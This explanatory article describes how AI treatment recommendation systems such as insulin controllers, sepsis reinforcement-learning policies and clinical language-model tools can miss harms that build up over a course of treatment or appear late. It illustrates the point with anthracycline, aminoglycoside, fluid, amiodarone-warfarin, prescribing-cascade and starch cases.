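# Cumulative and delayed harms in AI treatment recommendation systems

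## How AI systems recommend a course of treatment

A treatment recommendation system is software that suggests a treatment or dose for a particular patient, usually many times as the patient's condition changes. The suggestion may be a warning on a doctor's screen, a dose that a pump delivers automatically, or a paragraph of advice. Doctors and pharmacists have long had ways to judge whether a single prescription is right for a patient on a given day, but these miss some of the worst injuries, which come from the sequence of treatments. A drug may do damage that grows with the total amount received, or an organ may fail years after the treatment that injured it. Doctors call any harm to a patient during or after treatment an adverse event, and they record it before anyone knows whether the treatment caused it.

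Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and can kill, is a clear example of treatment as a sequence of decisions. In a hypothetical but typical case, a 68-year-old woman arrives in intensive care at 8 a.m. with pneumonia, sepsis and very low blood pressure. Her doctors can raise the pressure mainly by giving fluid into a vein or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. They give a litre of fluid and the pressure rises. By noon it has fallen again, so they give a second litre, then a third at 4 p.m. and a fourth at 8 p.m. By midnight some of that fluid has leaked from her blood vessels into her lungs, and her oxygen level is falling. A fifth litre might well put her on a ventilator. Patients on ventilators usually need a sedative, and sedatives tend to lower blood pressure, so she would need more vasopressor too. The doctors could still choose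 between fluid and a vasopressor at noon, but by midnight their earlier decisions, each of them reasonable, have left them almost no choice.

*Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (2026), a review of AI in drug dosing, describes dosing in general as a chain of choices in which each step affects the next and the whole chain determines the outcome. Sepsis has become the usual test case for software that plans such chains. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, attributes this to the fact that doctors treat sepsis step by step, its outcomes are grave, and researchers have large collections of records to work from.

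### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of treatment recommendation system is the rule-based alert in the electronic health record. Someone writes the conditions for an alert in advance, such as an order for penicillin when the patient is allergic to it or a dose above a stated maximum, and the program checks each order against them. Hospitals have used such alerts for decades, and they are a routine part of prescribing. Their best-known weakness is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many warnings start to dismiss them. Zhao counts alert fatigue among the harms that can follow even when a model is accurate when tested in isolation.

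Dosing controllers go further and act without waiting for a doctor. The most advanced deliver insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or none. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm works out the dose, and a pump gives it. Regulators approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. According to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, it adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes, which comes to 288 times a day. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* (2026) notes that users of most systems still have to trigger the mealtime dose themselves.

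These devices are standard care in some places and rare in others. Two years into a national programme, 73 per cent of children with type 1 diabetes in England and Wales used one, compared with 18 per cent of patients of all ages in England, according to The Diabetes Times' *World-first NHS artificial pancreas rollout helps children with diabetes* (2026). The programme began with children, which explains much of the gap. Cost is an obstacle even in rich countries, according to *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (2026), a position statement by the European and American diabetes associations.

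The evidence for the devices is good. In one randomised trial, which *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (2026) cites, patients' time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent over six months, with no increase in severe low-glucose episodes. Insulin is also well suited to automation because the effect of a dose shows on the sensor within hours, sooner than with most other treatments, so the controller can correct its own mistakes.

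The third kind uses reinforcement learning (RL), a form of machine learning that finds a policy, or rule for which treatment to give in each situation, from the long-run results of sequences of actions. Almost all of this work is still research on old records. In a typical example, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV, a public database of American hospital records, to train a policy for dosing glucocorticoids, hormones that reduce inflammation, in daily steps. They then checked the policy on a second database. Another sepsis project on MIMIC-IV, *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), involved no clinical deployment or contact with patients.

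A few learned systems have been tried in hospitals. The developers of the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis policy, planned to run it in real time in four British intensive care units, according to Veeva's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2*. A reinforcement learning system for insulin dosing was tested on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no comparison group, so the effect of the software can't be separated from the effect of being in hospital.

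Ying and colleagues ran a stronger test of a machine-learning insulin adviser in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025). In their randomised trial of 149 adults, the adviser did no worse than senior physicians. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that patients' glucose was in range 76.4 per cent of the time with the adviser and 73.6 per cent with the physicians over five days. A trial of that length can show whether glucose is under control, but it is far too short to show any effect that builds up.

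The fourth kind, general-purpose language models and the medical products built on them, is the newest and has spread fastest. These systems answer typed questions in ordinary prose. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes research on OpenEvidence, one such platform for clinicians. The platform's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the 270 million queries they submitted, 51.9 per cent concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and the users often asked about fields outside their own specialty. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that competitors include OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and a chatbot from the reference service UpToDate.

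Surveys suggest that doctors often use AI to look things up rather than to make decisions for them. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 39 per cent of physicians said they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 17 per cent used it to assist with diagnosis. But a doctor who asks a model which drug to add next for a particular patient is using a treatment recommendation system, whatever its maker calls it. If the doctor asks again the following week, the model will not take the earlier treatment into account unless the doctor types it in or the hospital has connected the model to its records.

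Zhao proposes that the evidence required of a system should rise with how immediately and how irreversibly it acts. The insulin controllers act immediately, and they have gone through the randomised trials that this standard would call for. The language models only advise, but they do so on every kind of treatment, including irreversible ones. The OpenEvidence research measured who asks and what they ask, but not what happened to the patients.

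### The terms of reinforcement learning

Most of the technical work on whole courses of treatment uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL), and the case of the woman with sepsis is enough to explain it. RL divides time into steps. Her doctors worked in four-hour steps. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that the AI Clinician's first version did too.

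The state is the information about the patient that the policy uses to make a decision. At noon, it might include the patient's age, blood pressure, oxygen level and blood tests. The action is the amount of fluid and vasopressor that the doctors can choose to give. The policy takes the state and returns an action. A very crude policy would be "if mean blood pressure is below 65, give a litre of fluid; otherwise give nothing". Statisticians studied sequences of such rules before computer scientists did, and call them dynamic treatment regimes.

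The reward is the number that the learning system is trained to make as large as possible over the whole course of treatment. A designer might award +1 if she leaves hospital alive and −1 if she dies. Because that signal comes so late, designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, give the example of scores for how ill the patient is at each step. The system then learns to maximise a sum of the form

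r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ looks like a technicality, but it matters a good deal for late harm. With γ at 0.99 and four-hour steps, an injury 30 days away lies 180 steps ahead, and it enters the sum at 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16 per cent of its full weight. Designers can set γ to 1 when the course of treatment has a definite end. Even then, a reward that stops at discharge contains no term at all for kidney damage that a doctor finds the following year.

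The last term is the Markov property, the assumption that the present state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. In symbols,

Pr(next state, reward | present state, action) = Pr(next state, reward | all past states and actions, present state, action).

Suppose a second patient has the same blood pressure, oxygen level and blood tests at eight in the evening, but has received one litre of fluid where the woman has received three. If the state leaves out the running total of fluid, the policy cannot distinguish the two patients and must recommend the same treatment for both. Their prospects differ, so the Markov assumption is false for that state. Adding the total brings the assumption closer to the truth, and Perera and colleagues list cumulative fluid balance among the commonly used features. They also say that real problems rarely satisfy the Markov property, and that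 most medical RL assumes it anyway because it makes the mathematics manageable.

### Why the learning happens on old records

A program can learn to play Go by trying moves, including bad ones, and learning from the results, even if it loses many games. In intensive care, the same method would mean trying doses on patients to learn their effects. No hospital would allow that, so medical RL is nearly always offline RL, which learns only from past records.

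AI systems can sometimes learn by experimenting when a mistake would do little harm. Researchers have randomised the messages that health apps send to people's phones, and have trained some systems on simulated patients. The insulin system used with 16 patients was partly trained on a simulated patient, which was itself a model that could be wrong.

The biggest drawback of offline learning is confounding, the distortion that arises because sicker patients were given different treatments for reasons that also affect their outcomes. Doctors give the highest doses of vasopressor to the patients closest to death, so high doses are associated with death in the records, and a naive program would infer that the drug kills. If the records show how sick each patient was, a statistician can at least partly correct for this. But as Zhao points out, the records only partly capture the reasons for treating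 the sickest patients differently. A doctor may have raised a dose because a nurse noticed that the patient looked grey, for example, and neither may have written it down.

The records also hold the least evidence about treatments that depart from doctors' usual practice, because they only show what happened after the treatments doctors chose. If doctors almost never give a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, even millions of records may hold almost no evidence about its effects on those patients, and a policy's recommendation of that dose is a guess.

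Readers should be careful with the results in this literature. Perera and colleagues write that an early sepsis policy reduced mortality by 1.8 per cent, but that figure was an estimate from old records, and no doctor had used the policy to treat a patient.

### One bad decision, or a bad sequence

If the woman's chart recorded a penicillin allergy and someone ordered penicillin, the order would be wrong as soon as it was written. A colleague who saw only the order and the chart would stop it, and so would a simple alert. But the same colleague would probably have signed any one of the orders that made up the four litres of fluid if he had seen it with her readings at that hour.

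For drugs, this can be calculated. Suppose the woman does go onto a ventilator and receives equal doses of a sedative every four hours. The sedative has a half-life of twelve hours, meaning her body takes that long to remove half of the amount present. About 79 per cent of the amount in her body after one dose (2 to the power −4/12) is still there when she receives the next. The amount just after a dose therefore climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.794), or nearly five times a single dose, and comes close to that level in about two days. If sepsis damages the organs that clear the drug and the half-life doubles to 24 hours, the amount climbs towards nine times a single dose, yet a rule that caps only the size of each dose would still allow every dose.

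As a working test, a single decision caused the harm if a reviewer can find the fault from that decision and the patient's condition at the time, and the sequence of decisions caused it if the reviewer needs to see the whole course of treatment. A delay before the harm appears does not show that a sequence caused it, since a single dose can also cause an injury that appears only years later.

Sometimes a single litre or dose in a bad sequence goes over the limit, and a checker that knew both the running total and the limit could catch it. But for many treatments nobody knows exactly where the limit lies for a given patient, and the decision to regret is often earlier than the last one before the harm. The woman's doctors can refuse the fifth litre at midnight, and they probably should. The better time to change course was noon, when her blood pressure had dropped again, her oxygen was not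 yet falling and a second litre looked like a reasonable order.

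## Listing the harms that build up or arrive late

Anyone who builds or reviews a treatment recommendation system needs a list of the injuries it could cause. For courses of treatment, these injuries fall into two overlapping categories. Cumulative toxicity is harm that depends on the total amount of a treatment a patient has received over time. A delayed adverse event is an injury that appears well after the decision that caused it. Harm from too much fluid is cumulative but appears within hours, while some chemotherapy drugs cause damage that is both cumulative and delayed.

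Sorting the list by mechanism helps because the mechanism determines what the software has to count: milligrams over a lifetime, days of treatment, litres since admission, or weeks since the last tablet. A designer also needs to know how long each harm takes to appear, which measurement would reveal it sooner, and whether doctors can reverse it.

### Damage that follows the lifetime dose

Doxorubicin is an anthracycline, one of a family of chemotherapy drugs that kill cancer cells and also injure heart muscle. Doctors measure doses in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²). A patient who takes it alone usually receives 60 to 75 mg/m² every three weeks.

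*Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin* (Swain, Whaley and Ewer, 2003) reanalysed three trials in which 630 patients had received doxorubicin with a placebo instead of a heart-protecting drug. Thirty-two of the patients developed heart failure that a cardiologist attributed to doxorubicin. The researchers estimated the risk of heart failure using a survival curve with cumulative dose in place of time. Their estimates were well above those of an older analysis and, at 500 mg/m², towards the top of the range in the current American label, Pfizer's *DOXORUBICIN*.

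| Cumulative dose (mg/m²) | Older analysis | Swain and colleagues | Pfizer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | – | 2% | 1–2% |
| 400 | 3% | 5% | 3–5% |
| 450 | – | 8% | 5–8% |
| 500 | – | 16% | 6–20% |
| 550 | 7% | 26% | – |
| 700 | 18% | 48% | – |

The label's figures are for cardiomyopathy (damage to the heart muscle), which includes heart failure. The Swain curve is less certain at the highest doses, because only 41 patients were still under observation at 550 mg/m² and seven at 700. The standard error of the 48 per cent estimate is more than nine percentage points. The steep rise after 400 mg/m² is better supported, and it was steeper in patients over 65.

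At 60 mg/m² of doxorubicin per dose, a patient's total passes 400 mg/m² with the seventh dose and 500 with the ninth, though the ninth order looks the same as the first. Doctors following the label also count earlier doses of other anthracyclines, which may be in another hospital's records. A standard course after breast cancer surgery is four doses, or 240 mg/m². If the cancer returns ten years later, a system that starts counting from zero will underestimate the patient's total by 240 mg/m².

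No anthracycline dose cleanly separates safe from unsafe. In *Heart failure after treatment for breast cancer*, patients who received a median dose of 240 mg/m² developed heart failure at 3.3 times the rate of patients who received no anthracycline. At a median of 300 mg/m², the rate was 8.6 times as high. The absolute risk at such doses is usually small. *Distinct risk profiles of heart failure and non-heart failure major adverse cardiovascular* reports that only 24 of 1,328 patients with early breast cancer developed heart failure over a median of 7.7 years, and that not all of them had received an anthracycline. Most oncologists would accept that risk for a drug that can prevent a fatal relapse, so a hazard list should record the risk at each dose and leave the choice of a limit for later.

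The sources disagree about how late the damage appears. According to the label, it can appear up to several years after treatment. *A systematic review of long-term cardiotoxic effects of treatment in survivors* describes children treated for leukaemia, of whom 0.4 per cent had heart failure six months after treatment, 1.2 per cent after five years and 2.4 per cent after fifteen. But Cardinale, Colombo and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection of anthracycline cardiotoxicity and improvement with heart failure therapy*, concluded that most of the damage occurs within the first year.

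*Anthracycline Chemotherapy and Cardiotoxicity*, a review, describes a study that followed 2,625 patients with regular heart scans. The scans measured the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that it pumps out with each beat. In 226 patients, it fell by at least ten points to below 50 per cent. Ninety-eight per cent of these falls came within twelve months, at a median of three and a half months after chemotherapy ended. The leukaemia figures, by contrast, came from hospital admissions and outpatient claims for heart failure. The most likely explanation is that much of the late heart failure begins as early damage that nobody has looked for, although the study's median follow-up of about five years is too short to rule out new damage after fifteen.

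Ejection fraction is an imperfect warning of heart failure. Swain and colleagues called it a poor predictor because two thirds of the patients with heart failure had lost 30 points or fewer, and the size of the fall was only weakly related to how ill they became. Their figures suggest it is slightly better than that. During the trials, 149 patients had a cardiac event, which in most cases meant a marked fall in ejection fraction, and they included 29 of the 32 patients who developed heart failure. So the scans picked up nearly everyone who developed heart failure, along with about four times as many people who did not.

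An early scan is still worth having because the damage is reversible for a short time. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines* describes 201 affected patients. Among those who began heart failure drugs within two months of finishing chemotherapy, 64 per cent recovered their ejection fraction. Nobody who started after six months recovered completely, and after a year even partial improvement was almost impossible. Patients who started late may have been sicker to begin with, so the delay may not account for the whole difference. Full recovery was rarer in the cohort of 2,625, where 11 per cent of the affected patients returned to their original ejection fraction and 71 per cent improved partially. Recovery doesn't always last. In *Clinical features of anthracycline‐induced cardiotoxicity in patients with malignant lymphoma*, 21 of 48 affected patients regained a normal ejection fraction, but six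 of them later lost it.

Doxorubicin needs a second entry in the list because it can also cause leukaemia, which a heart scan would not detect. According to the label, the cumulative incidence in two breast cancer trials ranged from 0.2 per cent at five years to 1.5 per cent at ten, and these leukaemias generally appear within one to three years of treatment.

### Organ stress that grows with days of exposure

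Aminoglycosides, such as gentamicin, are antibiotics that hospitals give for severe infections, including sepsis. The kidneys filter them out of the blood, but the cells lining the kidney's tubules absorb some of the drug and hold it long after the blood level has fallen. A blood test before the next dose can therefore show an acceptable level while the drug is still building up in the kidneys.

Kidney injury from gentamicin is uncommon in the first few days and usually appears after five to seven days of treatment or later, but even a short course carries some risk. A later analysis of a trial in staphylococcal bloodstream infection found that kidney function declined in 22 per cent of patients who received low-dose gentamicin at the start of treatment and in 8 per cent of those who did not. Many of the gentamicin patients also received a different main antibiotic from the other patients,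 so gentamicin may not explain the whole difference.

Total milligrams are a poor measure of this hazard. The tubule cells can absorb only so much of the drug at once, so one large daily dose tends to harm the kidney less than the same amount split into three. Days of treatment, including any recent earlier course, are a better measure. The standard warning sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, but this happens only after the kidneys have lost much of their filtering capacity. A rising drug level just before each dose can be an earlier sign. Most patients' kidneys recover over some weeks once treatment stops.

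The same drugs kill the sensory cells of the inner ear, which do not grow back, so the hearing loss is usually permanent. It can appear or worsen weeks after the last dose. It tends to begin at frequencies above those of speech, so the patient notices nothing at first and only a high-frequency hearing test will find it. A few people carry a genetic variant that can make them lose their hearing after very little of the drug, so counting days of treatment does not protect them.

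The harms of glucocorticoids also depend on how long the patient takes them. The drugs raise blood glucose within a day or so. After about three weeks, the adrenal glands may have stopped making enough of their own hormone, which makes it dangerous to stop the drugs abruptly. The glands generally recover over weeks or months. Over months, the drugs also thin the bones, and a collapsed vertebra does not regain its height. A week's treatment for sepsis carries little of these longer-term risks by itself, but a patient with lung disease who receives six short courses in a year from four different doctors needs monitoring.

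### Fluid in repeated small amounts

The woman with sepsis in the opening case received four litres of fluid in twelve hours. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) gives the most widely used definition of fluid overload in intensive care, which is a rise of more than 5 per cent in body weight since admission. In a 70-kilogram patient, that is a net gain of about three and a half litres of fluid.

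Fluid overload can sustain itself. A litre of fluid often improves the circulation for less than an hour, but much of it stays in the body. As pressure rises in the veins that drain the kidneys, the patient makes less urine. A doctor may take this as a sign of dehydration and give another litre, which makes the congestion worse. A policy that uses urine output but not the running total of fluid could learn the same mistake from doctors' records.

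The total must also include fluid given for purposes other than resuscitation. McMullan and Silversides point out that routine maintenance fluid and the liquid used to dilute drugs are the largest sources of fluid in critically ill patients. Software that counts only orders for resuscitation fluid would therefore miss most of the total.

Five randomised trials have compared smaller with larger amounts, and their results divide by setting.

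| Trial | Patients | Fluid: less v more | Result: less v more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAST | Over 3,000 African children with severe febrile illness | No rapid infusion v rapid infusion | Deaths by 48 hours: 7.3% v about 10.5% |
| Andrews | Zambian adults with sepsis and low blood pressure | 2 v 3.5 litres in 6 hours | Deaths: 33% v 48.1% |
| CLASSIC | 1,554 adults in intensive care | 1.8 v 3.8 litres during the trial | Deaths by 90 days: 42.3% v 42.1% |
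| CLOVERS | 1,563 American adults | 2.1 litres less in 24 hours | Deaths before discharge home by 90 days: 14.0% v 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 963 adults in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland | 1.1 v 2.2 litres in 24 hours | Days alive and out of hospital by day 90: 76 v 76 |

In the two African trials, more patients died in the groups given more fluid. The Andrews trial tested a package that also included vasopressors and blood transfusions, so its result can't be attributed to fluid alone. In FEAST, the extra deaths came from circulatory collapse rather than fluid in the lungs. The three trials in richer countries found almost no difference in their main outcomes.

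Observational studies are less favourable to fluid. In one large group of patients with septic shock, those who retained more fluid died more often, even after the researchers adjusted for severity of illness. Confounding may still explain this, as McMullan and Silversides caution, and it can distort results in either direction. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine observational studies of starting vasopressors early, which usually goes with giving less fluid. Four found lower mortality, one found higher mortality, three found no association, and one found a benefit only in patients with a particular pattern of low blood pressure. The review's two randomised trials, CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS, were both neutral.

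*Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* points out that a neutral result in a trial designed to show that one strategy is better does not establish that the two are equally safe. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) found that 16.4 per cent of patients in the restricted-fluid group had died by day 90, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who received more fluid. The confidence interval ranged from a 15 per cent lower risk with restriction to a 54 per cent higher risk.

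The same trial provides the most direct evidence of overload. Doctors reported pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, in 24 patients in the higher-volume group and three in the restricted group. The doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving, and the researchers accept that this may have inflated the difference. Despite this difference, about 15 per cent of patients in each group went onto a ventilator.

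None of this settles what the woman's doctors should have done at midnight. ARISE FLUIDS excluded anyone who had already received more than two litres, as she had by the afternoon. CLASSIC is closer to her case because its patients had typically received about three litres before they entered the trial, and restriction made no difference to their survival. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, a meta-analysis that combined trials with observational studies, also found similar mortality but less kidney and lung injury with restriction, though its observational evidence has the weakness already described. Together, these studies give a designer reason to track overload as a real hazard, but they don't supply one maximum volume for every patient.

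The list should also include giving too little fluid. McMullan and Silversides mention a trial in patients with severe lung injury in which restricting fluid shortened the time on a ventilator. A follow-up of the survivors linked restriction to long-term problems with memory and thinking, but this finding needs confirmation. The ARISE FLUIDS trial may provide more evidence on late effects. Howe, Macdonald and colleagues (2025), in *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, planned to record death and disability at six and twelve months, and data collection was due to finish in late 2026.

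Some software can encourage clinicians to give more fluid. American hospitals report their performance on SEP-1, a government measure of sepsis care that includes a fixed initial volume of fluid for many patients, and developers are working on tools to help them comply. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) warn that the fixed volume may conflict with the needs of patients at high risk from fluid. Such a tool counts fluid towards a minimum, so a reviewer should ask whether it also tracks a maximum.

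Daily weight, a running fluid balance and the amount of oxygen a patient needs can all reveal fluid overload before the lungs fill. Doctors can often remove the excess with diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys pass more water. Researchers don't yet know whether removing it improves survival, or how fast to remove it.

### Interactions across time

An ordinary interaction alert compares a new prescription with the patient's current drug list, so it can miss an interaction with a drug that has left the list but is still in the body. Amiodarone, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, is the classic example. It collects in fat and other tissues, and its American label gives an average half-life of about 58 days after long-term use (range 15 to 142). Three months after the last tablet, the average patient still has about a third of the drug, and a patient at the slow end of the range has nearly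 two thirds.

Amiodarone slows the breakdown of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and has a narrow margin between too little and too much. Doctors usually cut the warfarin dose by a third to a half when they prescribe the two together. Suppose a man stops amiodarone in March and develops a clot in his leg in April. His April medication list doesn't show amiodarone, though the drug is still in his body, so a program that reads only the list recommends an ordinary dose of warfarin. Over the next week or two, his blood becomes dangerously slow to clot.

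The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A woman who takes both drugs stops amiodarone but stays on her reduced dose of warfarin. As the amiodarone leaves her body over several months, that dose gradually becomes too low, and the first sign may be a stroke. In both cases, the INR, a routine blood test of clotting, would show the change in time if someone kept ordering it. Vitamin K or an adjusted dose corrects the INR, but neither undoes a stroke or a bleed into the brain.

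A doctor may also mistake a drug's side effect for a new disease and treat it with another drug. Paula Rochon and Jerry Gurwitz named this sequence a "prescribing cascade" in the 1990s. For example, a patient with high blood pressure starts amlodipine, and some weeks later her ankles swell, a common side effect. Her doctor suspects fluid retention and prescribes a diuretic. The diuretic lowers her potassium and makes her dizzy when she stands, and she may then receive a third drug or have a fall.

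Researchers in Ontario looked for this sequence in the records of about 41,000 older adults with high blood pressure. Within 90 days, 1.4 per cent of those who started a calcium channel blocker, the class that includes amlodipine, had also started a strong diuretic, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who started one of the main alternative drugs. Seven extra prescriptions per thousand patients is a small effect, but calcium channel blockers are among the most widely used drugs in the world.

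Each prescription in a cascade looks reasonable to someone who sees only the symptom. A doctor who asks a language model which diuretic to give a 78-year-old with swollen ankles may well get a sound answer about diuretics, even if another drug caused the swelling. To catch the cascade, the system needs to know when the patient started each drug or changed its dose, and it has to check whether the new symptom followed one of those changes. The harm can emerge weeks or months after the first prescription. It is often reversible if someone recognises it and withdraws or replaces the first drug, though some injuries, such as a broken hip, can cause lasting damage.

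### Early benefit with later injury

Doctors once widely used a fluid called hydroxyethyl starch to treat sepsis. Its large molecules tend to stay in the blood vessels longer than salt solutions, so a smaller volume can raise blood pressure. It seemed to work at the bedside. In CHEST, a trial of about 7,000 intensive care patients, new circulatory failure was less common with starch than with saline (36.5 versus 39.9 per cent). But 7.0 per cent of the starch patients needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys, compared with 5.8 per cent of the saline patients.

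The 6S trial, which Scandinavian researchers published in 2012, compared starch with Ringer's acetate, a salt solution, in 798 patients with severe sepsis. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving which. At 28 days, 39 per cent of the starch group and 36 per cent of the Ringer's group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. By day 90 the figures were 51 and 43 per cent. Between those dates, 47 patients died in the starch group and 28 in the Ringer's group. Doctors also treated more of the starch group with a kidney machine, 22 per cent against 16 per cent.

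Later evidence complicates the mortality result a little. When the 6S researchers followed the same patients to six months and a year, the mortality gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. CRISTAL, an unblinded trial, found lower mortality at 90 days in patients given a mixture of starches and similar fluids than in those given salt solutions. The evidence of kidney injury has been more consistent. The American regulator warned against using starch in critically ill patients in 2013 and advised doctors to monitor kidney function for at least 90 days after any infusion. The European Union suspended the products in 2022.

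The harm from starch is the hardest of these to detect in an individual patient. Creatinine and urine output show that the kidneys are failing, but sepsis often causes kidney failure too, and no routine test distinguishes the two causes. Researchers found the harm only by comparing large groups of patients and continuing to track them after they left intensive care. A learning system rewarded for improving blood pressure over the next few hours could well have learned to recommend starch.

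### A table for reviewers

A reviewer can start with the rows below and add one for every treatment the system can recommend. Treatments it cannot recommend also need rows if patients may already have received them, as with the woman whose breast cancer returns after ten years. The delays are typical, and an individual patient's can be much shorter or longer.

| Mechanism and case | Exposure to count | Delay before harm shows | Early sign | Reversibility |
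|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime dose: anthracyclines and the heart | Total mg/m² of all anthracyclines, plus chest radiotherapy | Months for a fall in ejection fraction; up to many years for heart failure | Ejection fraction on repeated scans, including after treatment ends | Often partial; best within two months of the last dose |
| Days of exposure: aminoglycosides and the kidney | Days of treatment, including recent courses | Usually five to seven days or more | Rising drug level before each dose, then creatinine | Usually recovers over weeks |
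| Days of exposure: aminoglycosides and hearing | Days of treatment over all courses | Days to weeks, sometimes after the last dose | High-frequency hearing test | Usually permanent |
| Days of exposure: glucocorticoids | Days and dose over all courses, from every prescriber | Days for glucose; weeks for the adrenal glands; months for bone | Glucose, morning cortisol, bone density | Glucose and glands usually recover; fractures may leave lasting damage |
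| Repeated small amounts: fluid in sepsis | All fluid in, including drug diluents, minus fluid out | Hours to days | Weight gain towards 5%, rising need for oxygen | Often, with diuretics; effect on survival unknown |
| Lingering drug: amiodarone with warfarin | Weeks since the last amiodarone tablet | Days to months after either drug starts or stops | INR | INR yes; stroke or brain haemorrhage often leaves lasting damage |
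| Prescribing cascade: amlodipine, then a diuretic | Start dates and dose changes for every drug | Weeks to months | New symptom soon after a new drug or higher dose | Often, if the first drug is withdrawn in time |
| Early benefit, later injury: starch in sepsis | Any starch received, and its total volume | Days for the kidneys; up to 90 days for the difference in deaths | Creatinine and urine output, though sepsis affects both | Kidneys sometimes recover |

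## Why checking each decision misses these harms, and what the system must remember

Most of the harms in the table above depend on earlier treatment, such as the total dose, the number of days, or a drug the patient has already stopped. Common safety checks mainly cover the proposed treatment and the patient's current condition. A check can therefore be accurate about everything it covers and still approve each decision in a series that leads to injury.

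### What the usual checks take as input

The simplest check is the dose-range check, which compares a drug's dose with a stored minimum and maximum, sometimes taking into account the patient's age, weight or kidney function. Many also cap the daily total. *Contraindicated drug–drug interactions and associated adverse drug reactions* (Laval, Goutelle and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a study of 4,543 children in hospital in Lyon. French rules forbid giving a form of aspirin with warfarin or a similar drug if the aspirin reaches 1 gram per dose or 3 grams per day, with a lower limit for patients who have had a peptic ulcer. The hospital's drug database flagged 33 of these combinations, but all were under the limit.

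A daily cap requires the system to remember only the past 24 hours, so the check gives the same result on the first day of treatment as on the sixtieth.

An interaction alert looks up the names of each pair of drugs on the patient's current list in a table. In the Lyon study, "current" meant any drug the child had received in the same 24 hours, and the software ignored the order in which the drugs were given. The researchers knew that a drug can stay active for five to seven half-lives, but they used the 24-hour window because calculating how much of every drug remained in every child was not feasible.

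The study contains a good example of what checking each decision misses. The rules forbid giving two aminoglycosides together. Laval and colleagues checked the administration times and correctly cleared 12 such alerts because the drugs had not overlapped. But the risk to the kidneys and hearing depends on the total days of treatment with any aminoglycoside, so if a child finishes gentamicin on Monday and starts amikacin on Tuesday, the days on gentamicin still count.

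Some transplant teams manually check for drug interactions over a longer period. *A Guidance for Concomitant Drug Reconciliation Prior to Allogeneic Hematopoietic Cell Transplantation* describes how staff review a young patient's drugs weeks or months before the transplant. Where possible, they stop any drug that might interact with the pre-transplant chemotherapy, usually allowing five to seven half-lives for it to clear. About 3 per cent of a drug is left after five half-lives and less than 1 per cent after seven. For amiodarone, five average half-lives last more than nine months.

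An alert program could do the same, but each drug needs its own time limit on the list. Keeping every drug there for nine months would add to alert fatigue, and doctors already receive many warnings that call for no action. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and Laval and colleagues rarely found that a forbidden combination had harmed a child.

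More sophisticated safeguards can be just as narrow. *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on sepsis records to predict a patient's next medications from the whole sequence of earlier measurements and notes. The model withholds predictions it scores as too uncertain. Among the predictions it issues, the method is meant to keep the expected share of unreliable ones below a level the user chooses, such as 10 per cent. Although each prediction uses the patient's history, the guarantee covers one decision at a time across a group of patients, so it does not limit the harm a single patient could accumulate over twenty recommendations.

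### The interaction rate

Researchers who build medication-recommendation models often report safety as an interaction rate. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *SafeDrug*, give a typical definition. Their model takes the patient's diagnoses and procedures from this visit and earlier ones, and returns a set of drug classes for this visit. A matrix D contains a 1 for each pair of classes with a reported interaction and a 0 for every other pair. For each patient,

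interaction rate = (recommended pairs with D = 1, summed over visits) / (all recommended pairs, summed over visits).

On MIMIC-III, an older version of the hospital database described earlier, SafeDrug's rate was 5.89 per cent, compared with 8.08 per cent in the doctors' own prescriptions.

The formula only pairs drugs within the same visit, so it misses an interaction between amiodarone prescribed in March and warfarin prescribed in April. It doesn't include doses or durations. The matrix D records only whether two drugs interact, so a minor interaction counts as much as a fatal one. SafeDrug also doesn't take the patient's earlier drugs as an input, so it would have to infer past treatment from diagnoses and procedures.

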